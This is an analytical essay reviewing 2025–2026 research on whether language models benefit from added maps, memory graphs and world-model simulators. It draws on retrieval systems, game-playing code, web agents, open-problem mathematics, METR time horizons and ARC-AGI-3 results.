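Gutiérrez and colleagues also examined 100 questions where the system missed a passage it needed. In 26 of them, none of the phrases left after filtering came from the right passages. In 50, at least half of the phrases the search started from were right, but the search still ranked other passages too high. The original HippoRAG could fail even earlier, when picking out the names in a question. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) describes a question that depended on two names, but the system picked out only one, a record label.

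It is unclear whether HippoRAG's resemblance to the brain matters. *The Interference Gap* (2026) found that related facts interfered with HippoRAG's retrieval about as much as with people's. But HippoRAG combines a sparse index inspired by the hippocampus with a graph search that is useful for reasons unrelated to the brain. Comparing it with a graph retriever not inspired by the hippocampus would show which of the two is responsible.

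A newer system, HyperAddress, relies on the language model's learned ability to connect a description to a name. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, give the example of a question about where the author of *Princeps Pastorum* died. One passage names the author as Pope John XXIII. As the model reads the passage and the question, a few of its attention heads, the units within each layer that retrieve information separately, connect the description to the pope's name before the model writes anything. The researchers identified the eight heads, of 1,152, that did this best. Replacing their output with its average cut the model's accuracy on such two-step questions from 40.1% to 19.7%. Doing the same to eight random heads lowered accuracy by at most four points.

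HyperAddress uses these heads' signals to decide where the graph search restarts and which links it favours. Compared with the best earlier method, it found 3.5 percentage points more of the needed passages, answered more than twice as fast and cost half as much to set up. The search depends on links that the language model makes itself, so HyperAddress is hard to describe as a language model with a missing map added.

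A graph covers only the documents it was built from, although developers can build another for a new collection. Systems that learn which passages belong together have the same limit. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) tested one that improved retrieval on the collection it learned from, but the learned associations did not transfer to other collections.

### A map of the model's own reasoning

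Yan (2025), in *External Hippocampus*, mapped the steps a language model takes when it solves problems. A small model first worked through about 10,000 problems, many of them mathematical. Software then turned each step into a vector and grouped similar steps into one state, which gave 3,345 states for the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-3B. The software linked states that followed one another and gave each state a trust score, the share of visits to it that led to a correct answer.

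When the model attempts a new problem, the system finds the state closest to the model's latest response. If that state's trust score is high, the system adds a hint to the prompt. If the score is low, it makes the model's choice of words more random and has it try again. After up to five rounds, the system takes the most common answer as final.

On 500 hard problems, this raised Qwen's score from 64.4% to 81.2% and that of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, from 68.0% to 71.4%. But the system with the map had several rounds of revision and a vote, while the baseline had a single attempt. When both had a single attempt, the map raised Qwen's score by only 0.4 points and Phi's by 0.6, or two and three problems. Yan also tried a vote over five answers produced without the map, which scored 59.8% for Qwen and 68.0% for Phi. That is a fairer comparison, but those answers were not revised. A better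 control would be the same rounds of revision with an empty map.

In another test, Yan gave the small Qwen model's map to a version with 7 billion weights, and did compare it with an empty map. The two maps did about equally well. Yan takes this as support for reusing maps between models, but a useful map should have done better than an empty one.

A map built from mathematics also failed to help with programming. The model solved 109 of 164 coding problems (66.46%) with or without it. The system took no action at 99.2% of the steps, because steps in writing code rarely resembled any state on the map. The map therefore provided almost no guidance on code, so the test doesn't show that its guidance was bad. The map is much closer to a record of familiar routes than to the comprehensive map Tolman had in mind.

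### Game rules written as code

A language model that plays a board game directly has to choose a move and keep track of the board at the same time. An older approach in AI is to write the rules in a formal language and have a planning program search for a solution. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules. Given a description of a game and records of a few games played at random, the model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position after each move and determines when the game ends and who has won.

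The researchers turned each recorded move into a test of whether the program predicts the same result. The language model received the error messages and revised its code until it passed every test or ran out of attempts. A standard method called *Monte Carlo tree search* then played the game. It tries many sequences of moves in the program, spends more time on those that lead to wins, and picks the most promising first move. For card games, the language model also wrote code that guesses the hidden cards from what the player has seen.

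The system matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the games, so Gemini couldn't have learned those from its training data. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the approach with Connect Four, and the program with search won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly. The study's experiments cost about $2 in total.

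Passing every test doesn't guarantee good play, as the paper's title suggests. One likely reason is that the tests come from a limited set of games. If those games were random, they may never have reached the positions that matter in games between strong players, so the tests can miss an error in a rarely used rule. Lehrach and colleagues don't try to correct the program during play.

These gains are the largest from any added part, and they carry over to new games because the language model can write a new program for each. But the match was somewhat uneven, because the search program could examine many future positions before each move, while the language model had to choose without that help. The result shows that search with exact rules beats a language model's direct judgement at such games, not that the model lacked knowledge of the rules, since it had written them down. A current model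 with a code interpreter could also write the search program itself, as GPT-6 Astra did in some games of ARC-AGI-3.

### Predicting the next web page

Web agents need a different kind of simulator because nobody can write out the rules of the whole internet. They also can't simply try actions and reverse them, because placing an order or deleting an account may be impossible to undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, which predicts the result of each possible action before taking one.

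Suppose the task is to find a computer disk in an online shop. GPT-4o sees the page and proposes actions, such as clicking "Office Products" or "Electronics". For each action, it describes in words how the page would change and rates the predicted result as completing the task (1), making progress (0.5) or wrong (0). The agent takes the action with the highest average rating, looks at the real page and starts again.

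The table gives the share of tasks completed on three tests. VisualWebArena uses resettable copies of websites, and the other two use live sites. Dreamer-7B is a version of the small model Qwen2-VL-7B that the researchers trained on 3.1 million examples of web pages before and after an action.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no prediction | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
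| Predictions by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Predictions by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Predictions by Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Trying actions and backtracking | 26.2% | Not possible | Not possible |

Prediction helped on all three tests when the predictions were good. Predictions from an untrained small model gave no benefit on two of them, so the extra deliberation can't explain the whole gain. But the live tests are small, and the improvement on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks out of 104. On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer took two to three times as long per task as the agent without prediction, while trying actions and backtracking took about ten times as long.

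Gu and colleagues got the best results by predicting only one step ahead, far short of the extended planning that LeCun wants from a world model that predicts representations. GPT-4o proposed the actions, predicted their results and rated them, so in the best version of WebDreamer the researchers added only instructions and a procedure for choosing. GPT-4o already had a usable model of how websites behave, but used it poorly when it chose actions directly.

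### A perfect simulator that agents rarely used

WebDreamer runs its simulator at every step. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents decide when to simulate. They tested nine models that handle images and text, on tasks such as crossing a frozen lake, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were always accurate.

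Most of the models did worse on average with an accurate simulator than without one. The exceptions were in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. In some settings, models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. When they did use it, they often simulated the wrong action, misread the result or failed to act on it. The code-based game players avoided these problems because their search program consulted the simulator automatically and chose the move.

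The GPT-5 models may have done better because they used the simulator well, but they may instead have largely ignored it. Qian and colleagues found that larger GPT models consulted it less often than smaller ones.

### Putting the simulator into training

Another option is to train the forecasts into the language model. Zhu gives a mathematical reason why one network can both act and predict. Let *h* be everything the agent has seen and done so far, *a* its next action and *o* what it then observes. By the rules of probability,

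*p*(*a*, *o* | *h*) = *p*(*a* | *h*) × *p*(*o* | *h*, *a*).

The first factor on the right is the agent's policy, and the second is a world model. A network that learns to continue records of actions and observations therefore learns something about both.

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights to write a short forecast and estimate its chance of success before acting. Training only on examples in this format taught it to write forecasts that looked sensible but were often wrong. The researchers therefore first trained it on a much larger body of recorded tasks, into which they had inserted summaries of what happened next. They then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts and realistic confidence. If the model gave itself a 90% chance, its confidence reward was 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 when it succeeded and 0 − 0.9²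 = −0.81 when it failed. The resulting model, which used no separate simulator, did better on search and mathematics tasks than models trained in other ways.

Developers can also train an agent inside a simulated world. The survey *World Models* traces this approach to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which agents learned entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network. The Dreamer agents, which are unrelated to WebDreamer, learn by practising on their own predictions. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate interactive environments that could also be used for training. Simulated practice is inexpensive and can't break a robot, but skills learned from faulty predictions may not transfer to the real world. The Dreamer agents are not language models, so their success is stronger evidence for using learned simulators in control tasks than for adding them to language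 models.

### Do the gains last as models improve?

An added part might be useful only until the language model can do the same job. In *A-RAG*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested HippoRAG 2 with an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-5-mini. They compared it with ordinary retrieval and with an agent that had no graph but could search by keyword or meaning, read whole passages and decide when to stop. The table shows the percentage of answers that another language model judged correct.

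| Questions | GPT-4o-mini, ordinary retrieval | GPT-4o-mini, HippoRAG 2 | GPT-5-mini, ordinary retrieval | GPT-5-mini, HippoRAG 2 | GPT-5-mini, search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.6 | 40.6 | 52.8 | 61.7 | 74.1 |
| HotpotQA | 74.5 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 94.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.6 | 64.7 | 50.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Medical texts | 75.3 | 72.0 | 86.1 | 78.2 | 93.1 |
| Novels | 68.5 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 54.3 | 85.3 |

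With the stronger model, the graph's advantage over ordinary retrieval grew on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining several facts, and fell on HotpotQA. On novels, a small gain turned into a large loss. HippoRAG 2 also uses a language model to extract and filter facts, so part of the change may come from a different graph or filter rather than better reasoning about the passages.

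The search agent is the more serious challenge to the graph. It beat HippoRAG 2 on three of the five sets with GPT-4o-mini and on all five with GPT-5-mini. A model that can find Hort's birthplace in one passage and then search for Montebello doesn't need a stored link between the two pages. It does need several rounds of searching, which a graph might shorten, but Du and colleagues didn't give the agent a graph to search.

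*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares graph-based retrieval with ordinary retrieval across models of different sizes. In tests of trained search agents, the graph's average advantage fell from 14.7 points to 9.7 when a model with 7 billion weights replaced one with 3 billion. In another system, moving from 7 billion to 32 billion weights reduced the average advantage only from 7.8 points to 7.2, and the advantage grew on the MuSiQue benchmark.

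The sizes of these advantages are hard to trust because the ordinary retriever had to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graphs appear to have covered only the passages supplied with the questions. The right passage is far easier to find in that smaller set. The trend across model sizes is more reliable, because each method presumably searched the same documents at every size. The largest model tested is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the graphs' advantage may be smaller now.

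### What the added parts contribute

The engineering claim holds for games with exact rules. Writing the rules once and searching them with ordinary software takes few resources and works better than asking a language model for each move. The claim probably also holds for other tasks where a program can check every step, such as scheduling. For questions about documents, an external store is clearly useful, but the case for organising it as a graph is weaker and depends on the questions. Yan's experiments give little reason to add a map of a model's own reasoning.

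A language model produced most of the content of the added map, memory or simulator in every experiment except Qian and colleagues', where the simulator was a copy of the environment. Language models extracted the facts in HippoRAG, wrote the rules of Connect Four and predicted what a click would do. These systems are therefore weak evidence that language models lack such knowledge, and better evidence that they use it more reliably when ordinary software stores it and decides when to consult it.

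A useful component is still far from general intelligence. A map of mathematics did not help with code, and a program written for Connect Four can't play poker. These systems can move to a new domain mostly because the language model can write a new program or build a new graph.

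## What the strongest systems of 2026 show

The best language models of 2026 often write their own programs and keep their own notes, so they depend less on researchers to build these aids. This makes them a good test of the prediction that language models will do badly on problems unlike those in their training data. By the end of 2026, that prediction had failed in mathematics, much of software and small unfamiliar games, but had held up better for physical tasks. It is less clear what these results mean for the claim that language models need added cognitive maps and world models to reach general intelligence, because companies publish little about how their systems work and few of the systems are language models alone.

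### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem tests generalisation well because its solution can't be in the training data. In mid-2025, AI systems made headlines by matching the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

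The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the zeros all lie where Riemann expected, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is off by at most √*x* × ln *x* / 8π, for all but small values of *x*. For the 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, the error is at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis while working with internal Claude models. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the models.

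OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of what a model can do with little help. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. For 42%, there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

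Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, which can take more persistence than insight to find.

Complete solutions to 63% of 372 problems amount to about 6% of the 4,000. Many mathematicians never solve a single problem of this kind. The figure also provides a success rate, which an earlier announcement lacked. In August, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had published ten advances on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, without reporting how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

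Each October result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very loosely estimate cost $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI, which had previously used teams of 10,000 agents, can't have done so for these results.

The reaction most relevant to generalisation comes from the mathematician Roman Sauer. His favourite technique replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how changing systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model that had only learned tricks tied to familiar problems would be unlikely to use the same technique in both. Even if the model only recombined existing ideas, most mathematicians do the same, and Sauer says they typically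 have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them. If that's right, the model produced reusable ideas as well as answers.

Proof checkers are not evidence for the architectural claim. A checker rejects invalid steps, but it doesn't propose new ones and contains no map of mathematics. A checker may not even have guided the search for the ten earlier results. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote the formal versions afterwards.

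A better defence is that mathematics suits language models unusually well. It consists of symbols, its rules never change, and a proof is either right or wrong. Zahavy conceded that mathematics may not need the physical simulation that he thinks science requires. The results therefore refute a general prediction that language models can't solve new problems, but not a narrower prediction about problems in the physical world.

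### Software tasks that take a day

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. METR estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, called its 80% horizon.

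The first two columns of figures below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column shows what the 80% horizon would be if an agent had the same independent chance of failing in every hour of work, as in LeCun's argument about multiplying errors. The chance of success would then halve each time the task got longer by one 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon.

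| Model (2025–26) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

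For all six models, the measured 80% horizon is shorter than constant risk would predict. They fail surprisingly often on short tasks, given how well they do on long ones. This is most likely because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A one-hour task may depend on one step that the model can't do, while a ten-hour task may consist of routine work. Length still matters, but the risk of failure doesn't build up as steadily as the formula describes.

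These figures are rough. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so few were long enough to help estimate a horizon of 17 hours. The figures also predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026, which can probably handle longer tasks.

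None of this work requires an engineer to supply a map of the software. The agent can read the files, run the code and look at the error messages, which helps a lot, but a human programmer gets the same help. Long software tasks are evidence against the architectural claim if "alone" permits ordinary tools, but otherwise have little bearing on it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn how an unfamiliar world works by acting in it, which mathematics and software mostly don't test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the rules in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. On each turn, the player receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. It gets no list of objects and no points along the way. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed on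 their first attempt. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with a *provider adapter*, a harness that preserves a model's reasoning between moves. The *standard harness* keeps only the notes the model chooses to keep.

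| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

The rise from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to nearly 100% for Astra is misleading because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the first score came from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. In the standard harness alone, OpenAI's models still improved greatly in five months, from 7.8% to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra and then to 70.3% with GPT-6.2.

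The adapter's effect suggests that much of the early trouble came from poor memory. In July, the official test discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of one game when the company kept that reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. No leading model had got past the first level of that game before.

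With its reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Access to its own history apparently helped it far more than long deliberation before each move. In a paper that won first place in the ARC Prize competition, Alexis Fox and co-authors similarly gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

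According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude company-specific settings so that models can compete on equal terms. That makes sense for ranking companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player doesn't forget their reasoning after each button press. The choice of harness hardly affects the architectural claim, because neither one contains a map or a simulator.

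The games offer some support for the functional claim. ARC Prize observed that Astra, the most successful player, turned the games into sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Astra thus built something like an explicit world model in its own text. This doesn't prove that it needed one, since nobody tested whether its score would fall without the shorthand.

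Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that makes such a model compulsory. It has a language model decide what the objects in a game are, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan. In July, Schema raised GPT-5.6's score on the public set of games from 13.3% to 95.35%. The second figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used a higher effort setting to rerun any game on which the system scored below 80, and kept the better result.

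That large gain supports the engineering claim, but the advantage may not have lasted long. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a different set of games, with preserved reasoning and no required program. Schema also gave GPT-5.6 a record of past moves, which the official harness had largely withheld, so some of the gain may have come from better memory rather than the program. Running GPT-5.6 with the same record but without the program would show how much.

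Results from ARC Prize's older test, ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles instead of games, bear less on the dispute. The winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A tiny network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That result shows that a system can solve some of these puzzles without first learning from a vast amount of text, but it doesn't show whether a language model needs anything added.

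### Rooms, objects and robots

An ARC-AGI-3 player sees the game as a flat grid, whereas someone walking through a house sees one room at a time, from changing angles, and has to fit these views together. A model could be excellent at the game but poor at combining views. The models in *Theory of Space*, for instance, could use a correct map but lost track of objects when they had to build their own.

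The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest another explanation for that failure. If a harness discards a model's reasoning from when it saw the sofa, the model may misplace the sofa later even though it can build a map. A test of spatial understanding should therefore include a condition that keeps the model's full record. If the model's map of the house still deteriorates in that condition, an added map becomes a more plausible remedy.

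Physical action is harder still, because a robot must cope with friction, clutter and delay as well as partial views. People had to supply the intermediate goals when V-JEPA 2's robot arms did longer tasks. A language model could plausibly supply those goals instead, and the world model could work out the movements. If such a robot did well at housework, it would support the engineering claim for robots, but it would not show that the language model could never have learned the movements.

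The definition of a language model is also unclear here. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sometimes uses the term for any large transformer that processes language along with code, images or tool commands. A language model trained to control a robot could still count under that definition, but under the narrow one, even a network that has learned from images does not. A prediction that "language models" will never do housework could therefore be true or false for the same robot, depending on the definition.

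### What is inside each system

The table lists each system's main parts and how its results bear on the architectural claim. Here, "alone" allows further training and general-purpose tools, but not a map or simulator supplied by engineers.

| System | Known parts | Bearing on the architectural claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, October mathematics | Language model; Lean proofs for 42% of results; about three hours of computation each | Against, for mathematics |
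| Claude models, Riemann hypothesis | Internal language models and a mathematician | Unclear, because a person took part |
| Agents in METR's tests | Language model, harness and coding tools | Against, for software |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness | Language model and its own notes | Against, for small games |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | The same model with its reasoning preserved | Against, for small games |
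| Schema | Language model that must write and test a simulator | None, because researchers required the simulator |
| V-JEPA 2's robot planner | Video encoder, action predictor and goals from people | None, because it isn't a language model |

The entries marked "against" are all uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them contains an undisclosed component for tracking states, such as a cognitive map. For the October results, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems.

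But this uncertainty is a weak defense of the architectural claim. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus have made predictions about these same companies' products and called those products language models. If ChatGPT's illegal chess moves count as evidence about language models, its solutions to geometry problems should count too, even though its design is undisclosed. Anyone who believes that a hidden component explains the recent success should also explain why the companies' earlier models, which were just as secret, lacked it.

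A more serious question is whether reinforcement learning explains the progress of 2026. Developers can let a model attempt problems in mathematics or programming and reward the solutions that pass a check. The model then learns from the results of its actions, and LeCun, Pezzulo and colleagues all consider this kind of learning important. If it does explain the progress, predicting text was not enough, and the critics were partly right. They would still be wrong about the architecture, because reinforcement learning changes a network's weights without adding a part.

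### Wilson and LeCun

People who accept all these results can still disagree about general intelligence. Wilson argued in July 2026 that AI had already met a common-sense definition of general intelligence for problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun replied that we still lack household robots and self-driving cars that learn quickly.

Wilson's claim looks stronger now than it did in July, since most of the mathematical results and Astra's game scores came later. Solving only 6% of a list of 4,000 open problems doesn't weaken the claim, because people call a colleague intelligent without expecting that colleague to solve most open problems. But the ordinary notion of intelligence does include learning on the job, and a model that starts each project without remembering the last one falls short of a person there, even on paper. Preserving reasoning within a game doesn't fix this, because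 the model's weights stay the same when the game ends.

LeCun's reply is compatible with Wilson's claim. According to Dina, LeCun accepts that language models handle symbol sequences well and pass exams. He objects that problems on paper leave out most of what children and animals can do. This is a strong objection if general intelligence means competence across the whole range of human cognitive tasks, because finding a cup in a stranger's kitchen takes perception, memory and planning as well as muscles.

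The absence of household robots is weaker evidence for LeCun's proposed remedy, an added world model. They could be missing because robot hands are clumsy, because there is little recorded data about touch, or because a mistake that only wastes time in software can break something in a kitchen. A world model might help with the second problem by getting more out of the data, but it can't make a hand less clumsy. No current approach, including LeCun's, has produced a household robot yet, so the absence counts against all of them.

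Wilson and LeCun also disagree about what new evidence would matter. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones. A high score would strengthen Wilson's case but wouldn't answer LeCun's objection, because the test takes place on a screen.
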